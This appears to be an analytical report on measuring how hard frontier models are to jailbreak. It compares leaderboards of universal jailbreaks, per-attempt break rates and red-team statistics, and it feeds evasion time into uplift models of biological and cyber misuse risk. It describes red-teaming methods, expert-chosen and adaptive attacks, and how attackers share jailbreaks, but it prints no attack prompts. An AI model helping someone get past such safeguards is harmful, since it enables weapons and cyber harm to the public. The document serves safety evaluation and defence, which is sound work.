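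The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions that are dangerous whatever the asker intends, and the other half stated a harmful purpose. To save resources, the testers first tried each attack on eight requests per field. If it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on 24 more, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on the full 72. An attack that worked on at least 75% of the 72 counted as universal for that field.

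Outsiders can't grade answers in the way Clymer and colleagues propose, because they have no access to the pre-mitigation versions of Claude or GPT. Timm and colleagues instead took answers from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the open model that FAR.AI had already jailbroken, and extracted a checklist of harmful content for each request. Automated graders then looked for that content. On 600 attempts that humans had also labeled, the graders reported a jailbreak in 2.3% of the cases where there was none and missed 23.6% of the real ones, so the leaderboard probably understates how many jailbreaks work. However, nobody checked whether the answers were scientifically correct, and a novice would need correct answers.

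| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The middle column is more worrying than the prices. Against Grok 4.5, 6% of the random attacks were universal in at least one field, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 2% to 46%. Someone who blindly picked one of the expert's attacks would probably have broken Grok on the first try. The expert's attacks did best in the same fields as the random ones, so random search seems to find the fields where a model is weak but underestimate how weak it is.

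Biology was again better protected than other fields. None of the random attacks was a universal jailbreak for biology against any of the four models, even Grok 4.5. The expert's attacks had included ten universal jailbreaks for biology against its predecessor, Grok 4.3, but none worked on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 was at least as vulnerable as Grok 4.3, which suggests that its developer had improved the protections for biology in particular.

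The $58 is the amount spent on using the model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. It leaves out the cost of writing the software and paying the people who ran it. Other ways of calculating the price give quite different results. For cyber requests to Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a price of $24. The technical paper also calculates what an attacker would spend by testing attacks one by one and stopping at the first reliable one. This calculation includes the cost of confirming that the jailbreak is reliable and gives less credit for near-duplicates, and it puts the price for the same requests to the same model at $206. Both methods rank the models in the same order, so the ranking deserves more trust than the dollar amounts.

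### Results per attempt

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a security startup, gives the chance that a jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical or biological weapons gets past a model's safeguards. As of early December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% for chemical and 2.9% for biological misuse. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2.3% and 3.3%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and 6.2%.

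Even at these low percentages, a persistent attacker can succeed. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one break after 24 attempts at Astra's biological safeguards, or after 11 at Gemini 4 Neon's. Getting 40 different answers would take roughly 1,400 attempts against Astra and 650 against Gemini. An attacker who makes over a thousand suspicious requests gives the developer many opportunities to ban the account. A low success rate therefore makes bans more effective, and bans limit how many attempts an attacker can make.

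Attempts are not really independent, though, because an attack that has just worked will often work again, and a hundred versions of a failed idea may all fail for the same reason. The same average success rate can describe a model that is jailbroken occasionally and unpredictably or one that a few attacks jailbreak every time.

### Why the rankings cannot be merged

These tests count different events and use different kinds of attacker, so their results can't be combined into one table that ranks every model by jailbreak resistance.

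| | AISI | Timm and colleagues | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Hours of an expert's time | Dollars spent on using the model | Chance of a break per attempt |
| What counts as success | A universal jailbreak with answers close to an unguarded model's | One attack that works on at least 75% of a field's requests | A single break |
| Who or what attacks | Specialists who develop attacks for the model | Software that combines known techniques | Attacks from public competitions |
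| Models compared | Unnamed systems released up to 2025 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 | 54 models, among them GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon |

Two models can rank differently depending on whether a test counts single breaks or looks for universal jailbreaks. Suppose attacks on model X succeed 5% of the time, but each success gets only one request answered and no universal jailbreak exists. Attacks on model Y succeed only 0.5% of the time, but a specialist can find a jailbreak in seven hours that works on nearly every request. Y is ten times better on Gray Swan's measure and much worse on AISI's. X is the safer model for a safety case about novices who need dozens of answers. Y may be safer against an expert who needs one answer, at least until someone publishes the jailbreak.

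The units can't be converted into one another either. The $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 is an estimate of the usage charges for a random search. A specialist wouldn't search at random, so that figure isn't comparable to the price of seven hours of a specialist's time, which might be $1,000. Dollar costs also depend on what the developer charges. If a company doubled its prices, its model would become twice as expensive to jailbreak by FAR.AI's method without any improvement in its safeguards.

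The tests differ on which field is best protected. In FAR.AI's results, biology was harder to break than chemistry for both of the weaker models. In Gray Swan's, all three models above scored slightly worse on biology than on chemistry. Both results could be right, because the tests used different models and requests. Anyone who describes a model as "strong on biology" therefore needs to name the test.

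Some findings are consistent across the different test methods. Jailbreak resistance varies enormously between developers, and a model can resist one kind of misuse well and another badly. Resistance also seems to come from sustained work on safeguards. Timm and colleagues think the two strongest models in their test owe their results to more than a year of improvements to layered defences, which fits AISI's finding that capability alone doesn't improve resistance.

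### Fixed lists and attackers who adapt

FAR.AI's software runs a fixed list of attacks. It doesn't change an attack in response to what the model does, whereas a real attacker who sees a refusal tries something else. Using the same attacks on every model makes the comparison fair, and the test is cheap enough to repeat.

Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which repeatedly query a model and adjust to its replies, because running them for so many attacks and requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such methods can be especially effective against the strongest models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. Their test is therefore much better at separating weak models from strong ones than at comparing the strong ones. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tie at zero, but one could be far easier for an adaptive attacker to break. In February 2026 AISI announced such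 an attack, an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. How much a score of zero proves is partly a statistical question, but statistics can't account for attacks that the test left out.

A fixed list of attacks also becomes outdated as developers block widely known ones. FAR.AI's team adapted public techniques because it expected exact copies to fail. Once a developer has trained its safeguards on the list, a better score may show only that they block the attacks on it.

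Gray Swan's competitions come closer to real conditions because people attack live models and can change their approach as they go. In its challenge of 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and achieved 157,308 breaks, or about one for every 36 messages. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter of participants, achieved any breaks, averaging 133 each. The average rate is therefore too high for the typical participant and probably much too low for the best, whose methods other people copy.

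A fixed list of attacks suits the short automatic test that follows each classifier update, because it quickly shows whether an old weakness has come back. But the hours cited in a safety case have to come from tests by skilled people with the freedom and time to adapt, because a real attacker will have both.

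## What does a failure to find a jailbreak prove?

Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours attacking Claude Fable 5 before its release and found no universal jailbreak. A safety case has to predict what attackers will achieve after release, when they may search for much longer. If 10,000 people each spend ten hours attacking a popular model, the total is 100,000 hours, roughly a hundred times as much as the test.

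### The arithmetic of a clean test

Assume for now that people find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour, regardless of who is searching or how long they have searched. The chance of finding none in t hours is then e^(−λt). At a rate of three per 1,000 hours, testers would find none in 1,000 hours only about 5% of the time, and less often at higher rates. Statisticians therefore call three per 1,000 hours the 95% upper bound on the rate after such a test. For a test of any length that finds no jailbreaks, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of hours.

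At that rate, outsiders would find about 300 universal jailbreaks in 100,000 hours. The true rate could be zero, but the test doesn't rule out one this high. To show that outsiders have at least a 95% chance of finding nothing in 100,000 hours, the developer would need an upper bound of about one universal jailbreak per two million hours. That would take 5.8 million hours of testing without finding one, or about 2,900 people testing full time for a year.

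An upper bound is not a forecast. To get the probability that outsiders find nothing, one has to start with an opinion about the rate (a "prior") and update it on the test result. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, did this for software failures, using a uniform prior, which treats every possible rate as equally likely. After t clean hours, the probability density of the rate is t·e^(−λt). Averaging the chance of s more clean hours, e^(−λs), over that density gives

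t/(t + s)

After 1,000 clean hours, the two methods give:

| Further hours of searching | Universal jailbreaks expected at the upper bound | Chance of finding none, with a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 30 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 300 | 1% |

So a clean test gives only even odds of another clean period of the same length.

Littlewood and Strigini admitted that the uniform prior is "rather unrealistic", because people usually know something about how a system was built. They therefore worked out how optimistic someone would have to be before testing to end up confident. In their example, a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and its owner wants even odds that it will run for another million. One prior that gives this result starts with a 46% chance of surviving a million hours. The 1,000 hours without failure raise that chance only to 50%, so nearly all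 the confidence comes from the prior.

A good track record could justify such optimism, but only if it is long. By another formula in the same paper, a method that has succeeded in all n previous projects has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding in the next, which is 80% after three successes. For jailbreaks, the record up to the end of 2025 gave reason for pessimism, since the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

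A test that finds no jailbreak is much better at showing that safeguards are not weak. AISI's expert broke one system in about seven hours. If 1,000 hours of equally skilled work finds no jailbreak in a new model, that model is almost certainly harder to break. At a rate of one jailbreak every seven hours, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is less than one in 10^60.

### The same problem in aircraft software

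Aviation regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli) calculates how long it would take to find a rare failure by testing. A program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails about once every ten billion hours. Testers should expect to wait over a million years to see one failure on a single computer, or 114 years on 10,000 computers.

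Faster testing helps only when the system receives few inputs in service. If a program receives one input a month and a tester can try one every tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 16 days. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so its testers save almost no time. A public chatbot is closer to the flight computer because everybody else can automate attacks just as its developer can.

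Fixing faults as testers find them doesn't solve the problem either. Butler and Finelli took six programs from an earlier experiment, fitted a trend to how the failure rate fell with each repair, and assumed that the trend would continue. Finding the last fault that had to be removed would still take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military command system whose average time between failures grew less than fourfold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Testers find the common faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves reliability less. Jailbreaks would probably follow the same pattern, with the well-known tricks found and fixed first.

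According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

AI developers face a harder version of the problem than developers of aircraft software, because attackers deliberately search for inputs that make a model fail and can reuse any they find.

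### A clean test followed by a break

Anthropic's early classifiers are a rare case where one large group of testers failed and the next succeeded. In the first exercise, 183 active participants spent over 3,000 hours on the prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 Anthropic put a version of the system online for a week and invited anyone to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

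With a uniform prior, 3,000 hours without a find give a 45% chance of another 3,700 without one. The upper bound allows for nearly four finds in those 3,700 hours, so one or two would be unremarkable. But the demo didn't test the formula fairly, because Anthropic had reworked the classifiers in the meantime to refuse fewer harmless requests. The demo was also easier than real misuse because an automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker could learn this only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have updated them in a real deployment.

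If participants put in about the same number of hours each day, Anthropic could have reported after five days that roughly 2,600 hours of effort had produced no universal jailbreak. That report would have been out of date by the end of the weekend. The later hours were probably more productive than the earlier ones, because Anthropic announced cash prizes only on the third day and participants had been practising on the same eight questions. The constant-rate model does not allow for this.

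### Which way the errors go

An hour of a casual tester's work is not equivalent to an hour of a specialist's. If the test consists of short sessions but some attackers will work for days, the bound is too low. If the testers are specialists and most outsiders are only playing around, the bound is too high. The developer can influence the testers but not the outsiders.

Rare talent also makes the bound too low. If one person in 1,000 can break a system and nobody else ever will, a group of 183 testers has an 83% chance of including none of those people, so the test will probably find nothing. Yet 100,000 outsiders would include about 100 of them. If we repeat the calculation with people in place of hours and all 183 fail, the 95% upper bound on the share of people who could succeed is 1.6%, or about 1,600 in 100,000. Adding hours from the same testers can therefore achieve less than adding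 new testers.

The bound is also too low because attackers share methods, while the model assumes that they start from nothing. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to 0DIN, a bounty programme for AI vulnerabilities, worked on Fable 5 on the day of its release. That was far fewer than the 91 that worked on Claude Opus 4.8, and there is no sign that any of the 11 was universal in Anthropic's sense. But outsiders could start with partial successes that had taken them no time on the new model. Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, other attackers can use it, so it hardly matters whether 299 more exist.

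Human hours are becoming a poor measure of search effort because AI systems now do much of the searching for jailbreaks. In Anthropic's demo, 339 people held about 300,000 chats in a week. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), software generated hundreds of thousands of attempts covering 7,826 harmful aims. Both models resisted most attacks, and the attacks that adapted to the model's replies worked best. If people did the testing and machines do the attacking, the bound is much too low. A developer with plenty of computing power can reverse this by running more automated attacks than outsiders could. Even then, it can't count the work that attackers do on other models. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open models and that worked directly on leading ones.

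The bound also depends on which jailbreaks are counted. Anthropic's first exercise produced no universal jailbreaks, or one if the break that relied on a software fault is included. With the central estimate of 4,720 hours from Sharma and colleagues, the upper bound is 0.6 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours if that break is excluded and 1.0 if it is included. A safety case should use the higher figure, since it covers the whole system and not just the classifiers.

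Strictly speaking, each patch creates a new system, so the count of testing hours without a jailbreak restarts at zero. A developer that retrains its classifiers daily and has 50 testers working eight hours a day never collects more than 400 hours on one version, so its upper bound on the jailbreak rate can't fall below 7.5 per 1,000 hours. That bound is usually too pessimistic, because most of the system stays the same and most patches help. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make the system. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the software for a long time without trouble.

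Patching can also make a clean test misleading. Suppose a developer fixes every jailbreak its testers find, restarts the test each time, and publishes the result once they go 1,000 hours without finding one. If each fix blocks only the reported method, so that testers still find an average of one jailbreak per 1,000 hours, each run has a 37% chance of being clean by luck. The developer will need fewer than three runs on average to get a clean one. Readers should therefore ask for the results of the failed runs as well as the clean one.

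### Giving the red team a head start

Most errors that make the bound too low arise because attackers have more time, people or tools than testers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, suggests compensating by giving the red team advantages that attackers lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser thresholds for when the safeguards step in. It also recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two don't share blind spots.

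This makes good use of limited testing hours, but nobody knows how much faster it makes the testers. If inside knowledge makes them ten times as fast, 1,000 hours without a jailbreak count as 10,000, and the chance that outsiders find nothing in 100,000 hours rises from 1% to 9%. Raising it to 95% would require testers to be 1,900 times as fast. A developer could estimate the speedup by having two groups attack an older, weaker system, one with inside knowledge and one without, and comparing how long they take. The speedup might be different for a stronger system, though, and inside knowledge can't substitute for a technique that nobody has invented yet.

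Tests with loosened thresholds are also hard to interpret when the red team succeeds. If testers can't break the weakened version, the real one is probably even safer. But if they can, the developer has learned only that a system it doesn't intend to release can be broken, and it has to try the same attack on the real one. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that there are no well-developed methods for turning such tests into a number that could settle a release decision.

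### Using the near misses

A count of universal jailbreaks leaves out most of what happened in a test. The count is zero whether the best tester got two of ten questions answered or nine. In Anthropic's first exercise, nobody got more than six answered in full detail, which is more reassuring than the zero alone. AISI's partial progress against Fable 5 is less reassuring.

A developer can use these partial results to forecast when somebody will succeed completely, as Clymer and colleagues do when they extend each tester's curve. It should also check how accurate its forecasts are. Littlewood and Strigini recommend testing which of several forecasting models would have predicted a program's later failures from its earlier ones. They thought this gave accurate results in many cases if the reliability target was modest. A red team could do the same by predicting the third month's results from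 those of the first two.

The method works only while future attacks resemble past ones. Butler and Finelli's six programs show how far a forecast can extend beyond its data. For one program, they had failure rates for six repairs. The lowest was about one in 1,300 inputs, and the target was below one in 300 trillion. A straight line on a graph can be extended to that target, but nothing in the data supports extending it that far. No trend would have predicted the universal jailbreak that the hypothetical Tester B found after 150 hours without success.

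### Claiming a cost instead of an absence

The most practical remedy is to make a weaker claim. British guidance for nuclear plants, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, told assessors never to assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed greater reliability had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. Similarly, a developer can claim that finding a jailbreak takes a lot of effort, rather than that none will be found, and rely on other measures to address the remaining risk.

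This needs far fewer hours of testing. A thousand hours without a universal jailbreak support the claim, with 95% confidence, that finding one takes at least 330 hours of work on average, though some attackers will get lucky and succeed much sooner. In the invented register entry, two red teams worked for 600 hours each without getting 40 answers, and the company claimed that a novice needs at least 300 hours. Under the constant-rate model, those 1,200 hours put the average at 400 or more. But if the average is exactly 400, a given attacker has a 53% chance of succeeding within 300 hours. To show that 95% of attackers would need more than 300 hours, the company would need about 17,500 hours of testing without a jailbreak. The 53% is probably too high for this task, since even a lucky attacker needs time to gather 40 answers, but the entry still claims more than the tests support.

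*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* takes the same approach when it gives Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol a minimum price. Random sampling also gives its results a stronger statistical basis than most red-teaming has. None of the 1,000 randomly sampled attacks was a universal jailbreak for either model, so we can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of the attacks in FAR.AI's collection are. This bound requires no assumptions about skill or fatigue, but it doesn't apply to attackers who choose their methods.

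### Can a bound be too cautious?

Clymer and colleagues worry that evaluations built on very cautious assumptions will "cry wolf" and burden companies for no benefit. The upper bound of 300 jailbreaks is a good example, because it depends only on the length of the test and would be the same for an unbreakable system. A regulator who treated it as a forecast would have to block every model, since nobody can collect 5.8 million hours of testing without a jailbreak. After a few years without a catastrophe, people would stop listening.

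Cautious assumptions also multiply. If a developer assumes that attackers are three times as numerous, three times as skilled and three times as quick to share as it expects, and its original expectations were right, its estimate will be 27 times too high. Someone reading only the final number can't tell how much of it comes from evidence and how much from added caution.

These are good reasons to publish a central estimate beside the bound. With a uniform prior, 1,000 clean hours give a median of about 70 universal jailbreaks in the next 100,000 hours. A developer that thinks this is far too high can explain what it knows about its safeguards to justify a lower figure. The objection doesn't justify treating a clean test as proof that no jailbreaks exist. A developer that wants a less alarming bound can test for longer, recruit better testers, or make a claim that 1,000 hours of testing can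 support.

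## How does the cost of a jailbreak become an estimate of risk?

A red team measures how much work a jailbreak takes, such as 300 hours to get 40 answers. Whether that is enough to prevent an attack depends on how much time the answers would save attackers and how long they are willing to keep trying. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, AISI asks what thresholds a developer could set on such measurements for a given level of risk. Clymer and colleagues try to answer this with the uplift model in their example safety case.

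### From hours to harm

In the model, safeguards slow attackers down, and some attackers give up before they succeed. The developer therefore needs to know how long an attack takes with and without help, and how long attackers will persist. The last column gives invented example values.

| Input | Meaning | Who estimates it | Invented value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Attempts per year | Threat experts | 20 |
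| D | Damage per successful attempt | Threat experts | Left as D |
| T | Time an attacker will invest before giving up | Threat experts | 60 days on average |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after t days if the developer withholds the model | Threat experts | 5% from day 180, zero before |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with the pre-mitigation model | Threat experts, using capability tests | 5% from day 20, zero before |
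| Q | Harmful requests an attacker would make per day without safeguards | Threat experts, using capability tests | 3 |
| E(r) | Time spent getting r requests past the safeguards | The red team | 100 days for 60 requests |

The yearly risk is the number of attempts, times the damage from each success, times the average chance that an attempt succeeds. To get that average, the developer takes the chance of success for each amount of time an attacker might invest and weights it by how likely attackers are to invest that much. If f(t) is the distribution of T, then

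R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded model minus the risk with no model:

U = R(post) − R(none)

In the paper, the equation for R(none) contains p_pre, although the definitions call for p_none. This must be a misprint, because it would compare the safeguarded model with an unguarded one, and the uplift could then never be above zero. The corrected equation is

R(none) = aD ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

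For R(post), the developer needs p_post, the chance of success against the safeguards, which comes from the red team's results. Someone who has extracted r answers from the safeguarded model has learned as much as someone who got the same answers from an unguarded one, but has spent longer doing it. The work takes r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them, so

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

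In the invented example, 60 requests at three a day take 20 days, after which the attacker has a 5% chance. Evading the safeguards adds 100 days, so the attacker reaches the same 5% chance on day 120.

### A worked example

Suppose attackers' willingness to spend time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days. The share of attackers still working after t days is then e^(−t/60). If nobody gave up, 20 attempts with a 5% chance each would produce one success a year, so the expected number of successes is simply the share of attackers who last long enough. (Clymer and colleagues count only people who spend more than two weeks as having made an attempt. About a fifth of these attackers would give up sooner, which the example ignores.)

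| Situation | Days needed | Expected successes per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model withheld | 180 | 0.050 | |
| Released without safeguards | 20 | 0.717 | 0.667 |
| Released with safeguards | 120 | 0.135 | 0.086 |
| Released with safeguards, but a universal jailbreak cuts evasion to one day | 21 | 0.705 | 0.655 |

If each success killed 10,000 people, releasing the safeguarded model would add about 860 expected deaths a year. With every other input unchanged, the universal jailbreak would raise this to about 6,550, nearly eight times as many. This comparison is a numerical version of the negation test. The jailbreak restores almost all of the 87% of uplift that the safeguards remove.

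The example treats the evasion time as a fixed 100 days, but in the model it is a random variable whose spread affects the uplift. Suppose half of attackers need 40 days and the other half 160. The average is still 100, but the uplift is 0.159, almost twice that in the example, because the faster half add more successes than the slower half take away. A developer that entered only the red team's average would underestimate the risk.

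### Are the six assumptions cautious?

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and think a developer can make all of them cautious. As written, most of them tend to make the model underestimate risk.

The risk model excludes attacks that succeed in less than two weeks, so it understates the risk if such attacks are possible. A developer could fix this by choosing a shorter minimum time and counting more people as attackers.

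They also assume a fixed number of attempts per year, spread evenly over time. This is not cautious if more people try because the model is helpful. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modelled individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when Righetti raised only the share of science graduates able to make a virus, to 10%, and below 33,000 when Righetti raised only the share who would try, to one in a million. With both changes, they exceeded 100,000. In the worked example, if releasing the model doubles the attempts from 20 to 40, the uplift rises from 0.086 to 0.221.

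Another assumption is that AI affects the risk only by changing how long an attack takes. But a good assistant might also make attackers who finish more likely to succeed, or make a successful attack more destructive. Doubling the chance of success or the damage would have the same effect as doubling the number of attempts. Doubling all three would raise the expected damage from 0.086 × D to about 1.03 × D, a twelvefold increase. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks that included the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage. AI increased the risk through all four factors, and no single one dominated.

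The model treats attempts as independent, although attackers can share jailbreaks. This assumption is acceptable only if the red team's results already account for sharing. Even then, an expected value does not show that one shared jailbreak could lead to several successes in the same year.

Another assumption is that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards. Attackers who get some answers from an open model instead would lose less time than the equation predicts, so this assumption also understates the risk. The red team can start with the easiest requests, which partly offsets this.

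Finally, they assume that attackers want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more. They advise setting this number at the most an attacker could use. This is cautious in the red-team exercise, where the developer retrains the safeguards after a tester has got that many answers, but it lowers the risk estimate in the equation for p_post. If attackers make six requests a day instead of three, they must get 120 requests past the safeguards to complete 20 days of unguarded work. If evasion time grows in proportion, it rises to 200 days, and the assistant no longer saves any time. At 1.5 requests a day, evasion takes only 50 days and the uplift triples to 0.262. A cautious developer should therefore use a high number in the test and a low one in the equation.

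### Where the conclusion flips

Suppose the company in the example accepts at most 0.1 extra successes a year, or one per decade. The table shows the uplift for different evasion times and levels of patience, with values above the limit in bold.

| Average time attackers will invest | Evasion takes 1 day | 50 days | 100 days | 150 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | **0.494** | 0.094 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
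| 60 days | **0.655** | **0.262** | 0.086 | 0.009 |
| 120 days | **0.616** | **0.335** | **0.145** | 0.019 |
| 240 days | **0.444** | **0.275** | **0.134** | 0.020 |

If evading the safeguards takes 100 days, the release passes when attackers will spend 60 days on average and fails when they will spend 120. The result changes at an average of about 68 days, which no expert could reliably distinguish from 60. The uplift would also exceed the limit with 24 attempts a year instead of 20. The result also depends on how patience is distributed among attackers. If every attacker gave up after exactly 60 days, the safeguards would reduce the uplift to zero, but a universal jailbreak would raise it to one full success a year.

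Uplift does not always increase with attackers' patience. If attackers give up after 240 days on average, nearly half would last the 180 days that the attack takes without AI, so the assistant makes less difference to whether they succeed.

The first and last columns are much more reassuring about the method. One day of evasion fails in every row and 150 days passes in every row, so a developer with either result could decide without knowing how patient attackers are. Clymer and colleagues similarly point out that experts may not need the model if jailbreaking takes longer than the answers would save. Here the assistant saves 160 days, so attackers who need more than 160 days to evade the safeguards would do better without it. (The equations would then give a negative uplift, since they assume that attackers use the assistant anyway. A sensible developer would count this as zero.)

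A developer can also run the calculation backwards to get the kind of threshold that AISI is looking for. If average patience is 60 days, the uplift reaches 0.1 when evasion takes about 94 days. The developer could enter that figure in a register of assumptions as the point below which jailbreak resistance is too weak. The red team's estimate is 100 days, so the margin for error is only about six days.

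### How good are the inputs?

Estimates of real threats are far too uncertain to settle such close calls. Righetti considered an AI system that enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps plan an attack. Righetti estimated that, without further safeguards, the system would raise the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic caused by such small-scale attackers from 0.15% to about 1%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. But the 90% interval runs from 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI and from 0.15% to 13% with it, so the upper end of each interval is at least 70 times the lower end.

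Other people's estimates show a similar increase. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed Righetti's work and gave median estimates that rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, though seeing Righetti's numbers may have influenced them. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists and 22 forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical capabilities. The surveys defined epidemics differently, so the levels are not comparable, but in each case the estimated risk rises five- to sevenfold.

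Experts can agree and still be wrong. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use language models from mid-2025, a few of which had their biosecurity safeguards removed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared the results with predictions from 77 people.

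| Share of novices completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median prediction of superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median prediction of virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median prediction of everyone | 12% | 27% |

The difference between the two groups of novices was not statistically significant. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the worst predictions, although the groups of forecasters were small. Models have improved a lot since mid-2025, so the trial is weak evidence about how much they help now. It is better evidence about the accuracy of expert judgment, which the uplift model depends on.

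A safety case becomes more cautious if experts overestimate what novices achieve with AI, but less cautious if they overestimate what novices achieve without it. This is because a higher R(none) leaves less uplift to attribute to the model. The virologists overestimated both, so a developer can't assume that pessimistic experts will produce a cautious estimate.

Laboratory skill is also only one obstacle to causing an outbreak. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a future trial in which 25% of novices succeed with language models and 5% succeed without them. The median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so the forecasters expected a fivefold increase in novices' success rate to only about double the risk.

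In the study by Murray and colleagues, nine cybersecurity experts made estimates, discussed them and then revised them. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. The uplift model multiplies the number of attempts and the damage by everything else, so a tenfold error in either makes the result wrong by a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using their own exact numbers to make decisions.

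### An estimate for cyberattacks

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimated how much cybercrime a very capable model could add under different release conditions. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculated that public access to a model with the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year.

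The calculation multiplies this harm by a number representing how much access attackers have, with ordinary public access set at 1. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut that number to about 0.015. Jailbreak resistance helps determine the number, along with identity checks, monitoring and protection of the weights. In the worked example, the safeguards leave 13% of the unguarded uplift. Reducing that to 1.5% would require 149 days of evasion instead of 100.

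Anterola and colleagues chose these access numbers themselves because they had no measurements from which to calculate them. They call for independent audits to replace the numbers. The 0.015 is therefore a target for a developer to meet, not evidence that any existing safeguards meet it.

The $68 billion estimate also leaves out how AI helps defenders. About 73% of the total comes from common crimes such as phishing and email fraud, where the team thinks defensive AI is most advanced. If defenders used AI to prevent three-quarters of the harm from these crimes, about $31 billion would remain. The total is very uncertain, but the conclusion that public access would cause more than $1 billion in harm holds both after this correction and across the whole range of the starting estimate. For biological attacks, the team thought there was too little evidence to set a numerical limit, and it did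 not estimate the number of attempts or the harm from each one.

### Attackers who react to the estimate

Better data would not solve every problem, because attackers learn and make choices. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that methods designed for natural disasters and engineering failures do not generally work for terrorism. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who has seen the ranking avoids the top two as too well defended and the bottom two as too difficult. The attacker then chooses the middle one, so publishing the ranking has made it wrong.

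Attackers can wait to start until a jailbreak is available. Suppose that in the worked example a universal jailbreak is available for a tenth of the year, and that anyone who starts during that period gets its full benefit. With the same number of attackers, the same patience and the same safeguards, the uplift is 0.142 if attempts are spread evenly over the year and 0.399 if half of the attackers wait for the jailbreak before starting.

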